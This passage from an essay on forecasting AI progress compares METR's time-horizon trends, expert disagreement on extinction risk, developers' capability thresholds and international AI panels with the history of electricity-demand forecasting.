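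The philosopher Will MacAskill uses COVID-19 to make the opposite point. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* recounts that some people predicted the virus would infect millions worldwide while it was still in Wuhan and newspapers were quoting experts who urged caution. MacAskill is right that a small number today is no argument against rapid growth. But epidemiologists knew why infections were doubling and roughly where growth had to stop, since each patient infected more than two others and the population was finite. AI has a comparable mechanism only if AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Even in the epidemic, Sweden's modelers projected far more deaths than occurred, because people changed their behavior.

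### METR's trend and the load curve

The best-known forecast of AI progress extends a trend line, as the utilities' forecasts did before 1973. The nonprofit METR gives AI systems software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, mostly by timing people who attempt it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success, according to METR's fitted curve. This length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the AI runs.

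*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the estimate with more tasks in January and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The table extends each rate for two years, starting from a horizon of 16 hours.

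| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Task length after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 170 hours, about a month's work |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 1,000 hours, about six months' work |
| 89 days | almost 300-fold | 4,700 hours, more than two years' work |

A utility that planned for 7 percent annual growth in demand and got 2 percent had a forecast about double the actual demand after 15 years. With METR's data, the choice of doubling time changes a two-year forecast by a factor of 27.

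The table starts at 16 hours because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that longer measurements are unreliable with the tasks METR had. METR posted the warning in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest, whereas utilities could measure the actual load every year.

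In November, METR published longer and more open-ended tests in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, growth continued on tasks a computer can check, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. But newer models were "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

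Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. That may have made some of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was. It can't explain growth since GPT-5, which already had a horizon of over two hours in August 2025.

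### When the line might bend

Growth in electricity use slowed when prices rose and most households that wanted an air conditioner had one. AI forecasters have suggested a few possible limits on AI progress but haven't agreed on one. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. This method trains a model by rewarding success, and companies could expand it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. It also works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress may spread slowly to other kinds of work.

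Fitting a different curve to the same data doesn't reveal where growth will level off. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani questioned the exponential and modeled other curves. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released beat their projection, and compares the mistake to years of forecasts that solar power was about to level off.

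For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten proposes assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next y years is then

y/(t + y).

AI's rapid growth has lasted about seven years. Based on that duration alone, there is a 22 percent chance that it ends within the next two. In 1973, after 25 years of steady growth in electricity use, the same calculation would have given a planner a 7 percent chance that the growth would end within two years and a 29 percent chance that it would end within ten. Growth slowed almost immediately. But a utility ordering a plant that took ten years to build should have used the ten-year estimate, and a 29 percent chance is a good reason to build in stages.

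Recent forecasts of AI benchmark results have mostly been too low, unlike the utilities' forecasts, which were too high. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practiced forecasters, reported in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that she had expected AI agents to struggle with 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. By February of that year, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

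The utilities may have shown assumption drag after demand slowed, and AI forecasters after progress accelerated. If so, the history of electricity forecasts is a reason to expect forecasters to notice a change late, whichever direction it takes, but it doesn't show that AI forecasts will be too high.

A larger difference is that the utilities were forecasting the quantity they needed to know, whereas a government needs to know what AI will do outside METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. He finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, AI completes real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though he adjusted the OpenAI figure himself. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a task length 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

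Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for people new to a project, while an expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for that leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which growth at METR's pace would close in about eight months. Naam's better evidence is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies. Employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a minister planning for effects on jobs or research should give Naam's figures more weight than the benchmark.

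### When experts differ a hundredfold

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept forecasts of AI benchmarks but object to using estimates of extinction risk in policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only from past cases, theory, or personal judgment. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but human extinction by AI has no similar precedent. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted small ones and understand the physics, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

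A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate rare risks accurately. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent and so greatly exaggerates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting this would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another, because the exaggeration affects only one forecast in a hundred and barely changes the score each time.

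Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The highest quarter of the experts' estimates were at least 100 times the lowest quarter of the superforecasters'.

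The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and can apply to a unique event. They had already accepted this use of probability, and object only to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers nobody can justify. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy too.

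Aryeh Englander raises an objection that is harder to answer in a comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's site. They conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Englander asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and he adds that governments should also check whether those policies would help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a reasonable principle of government but not evidence that the risk is small.

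People can use the cost-loss rule to make some decisions even though the forecasters disagree. The table shows whether each forecaster should pay for a precaution, assuming it would certainly prevent a loss of 1,000.

| Forecaster | Chance of the loss | Precaution costs 1 | Costs 10 | Costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert, 25th percentile | 0.25% | yes | no | no |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | yes | no | no |
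| Median AI expert | 3% | yes | yes | no |
| AI expert, 75th percentile | 12% | yes | yes | yes |

All four should accept the cheapest precaution, so a government can adopt it without deciding who is right. To decide on the precaution that costs 10, it has to choose whom to believe. Averaging the estimates doesn't avoid that choice. If nine experts say 0.1 percent and one says 20 percent, the average is about 2 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the one high estimate. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when estimates differ so much. The cost-loss rule does call for an average, but the weight given to the high estimate then determines the policy.

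The rule doesn't work if the loss has no limit. Some people count every future life that extinction would prevent. C/L is then almost zero, and the rule justifies nearly any precaution at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager. Governments can use the rule more safely for harms they can price, such as a cyberattack on a power grid.

Refusing to give a number also has a drawback. In 1976 President Ford's advisers had no estimate to lower as months passed without a new outbreak. A range of 0.4 to 3 percent would be a poor basis for banning AI research, but publishing it with the reasoning behind it would let officials see whether later evidence had changed it.

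### Developers' thresholds

Russell Alexander asked what observation should change the plan for the swine flu program. Several AI developers have partly answered the same question for AI by publishing capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated one of its models as "High" in cybersecurity risk for the first time. In August it said that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical designation on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. The threshold led OpenAI to restrict the model rather than halt it. OpenAI had only about seven months between the two levels to prepare.

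A company can also change its own conditions for acting. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on its rivals' progress, so the precaution lapses when competition is close, which may be when people most need it.

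According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has another threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development. In August, it said it did not believe it had reached that point. It also let METR's researchers examine internal data for 11 weeks.

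METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the increase at 1.9 times on the company's own index. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, short of a doubling. Cotra, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the same report shows that Anthropic has probably crossed that line. The estimate is too uncertain to settle this, and the index covers only tasks that are easy to check.

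Outsiders are in an even worse position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. That is a real concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Its forecasts can attract investors, and a finding that it has crossed a threshold can oblige it to spend more on security. The Northwest's utilities had a similar conflict of interest when they forecast the demand that would justify their own reactors.

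Outside evaluators with regular access would help, and Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since agreed to some form of this. Evaluators could do more if each threshold specified the measurement, the person who reads it and the deadline for acting. A threshold of two years' progress in one year should also specify how to treat an estimate of 1.3 to 3 years' progress.

### Scientific panels on AI

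Governments have begun setting up bodies for AI that resemble the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain and published its second edition in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, the panel has 40 members who serve until February 2029 and report every year. The assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, and Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) notes that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against.

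The UN panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and plans its first full report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also worries that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to beSpacific's *UN*. Health officials had the same worry about swine flu in 1976, and making vaccine before they needed it was a sound response. For AI, governments could similarly pay for testing laboratories and cyber defenses before anyone agrees on the size of the risk.

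AI panels can copy the IPCC's procedures more easily than its authority. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes and check the result against temperatures that anyone can measure. AI researchers know that models generally improve with more computing power and data, but they have no settled theory for predicting which dangerous abilities will appear or when. AI companies also own much of the best evidence.

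The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce a full assessment, and member governments approve each summary line by line. The process is slow, but it makes the findings hard for governments to disown. An AI panel can't wait that long. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reports. A panel could publish short updates on a few agreed measurements and save full reports for questions whose answers change more slowly, such as which safeguards work.

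### Checking the forecasts afterward

The forecasts may also change what they predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down and, in a second essay, set out what legislation should include. If developers or governments act on such warnings, AI may fall short of METR's trend, and critics will compare the trend to the forecasts that misled the utilities. If the warnings instead persuade rivals to speed up, the trend may look like an underestimate.

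Climate scientists can correct old projections for this because they have a record of actual emissions. A fair test of AI forecasts would need a similar record of how much computing power developers used, which safeguards they added and when they paused. Zvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is very different from doing a job, but it could be part of that record if other developers published it too.
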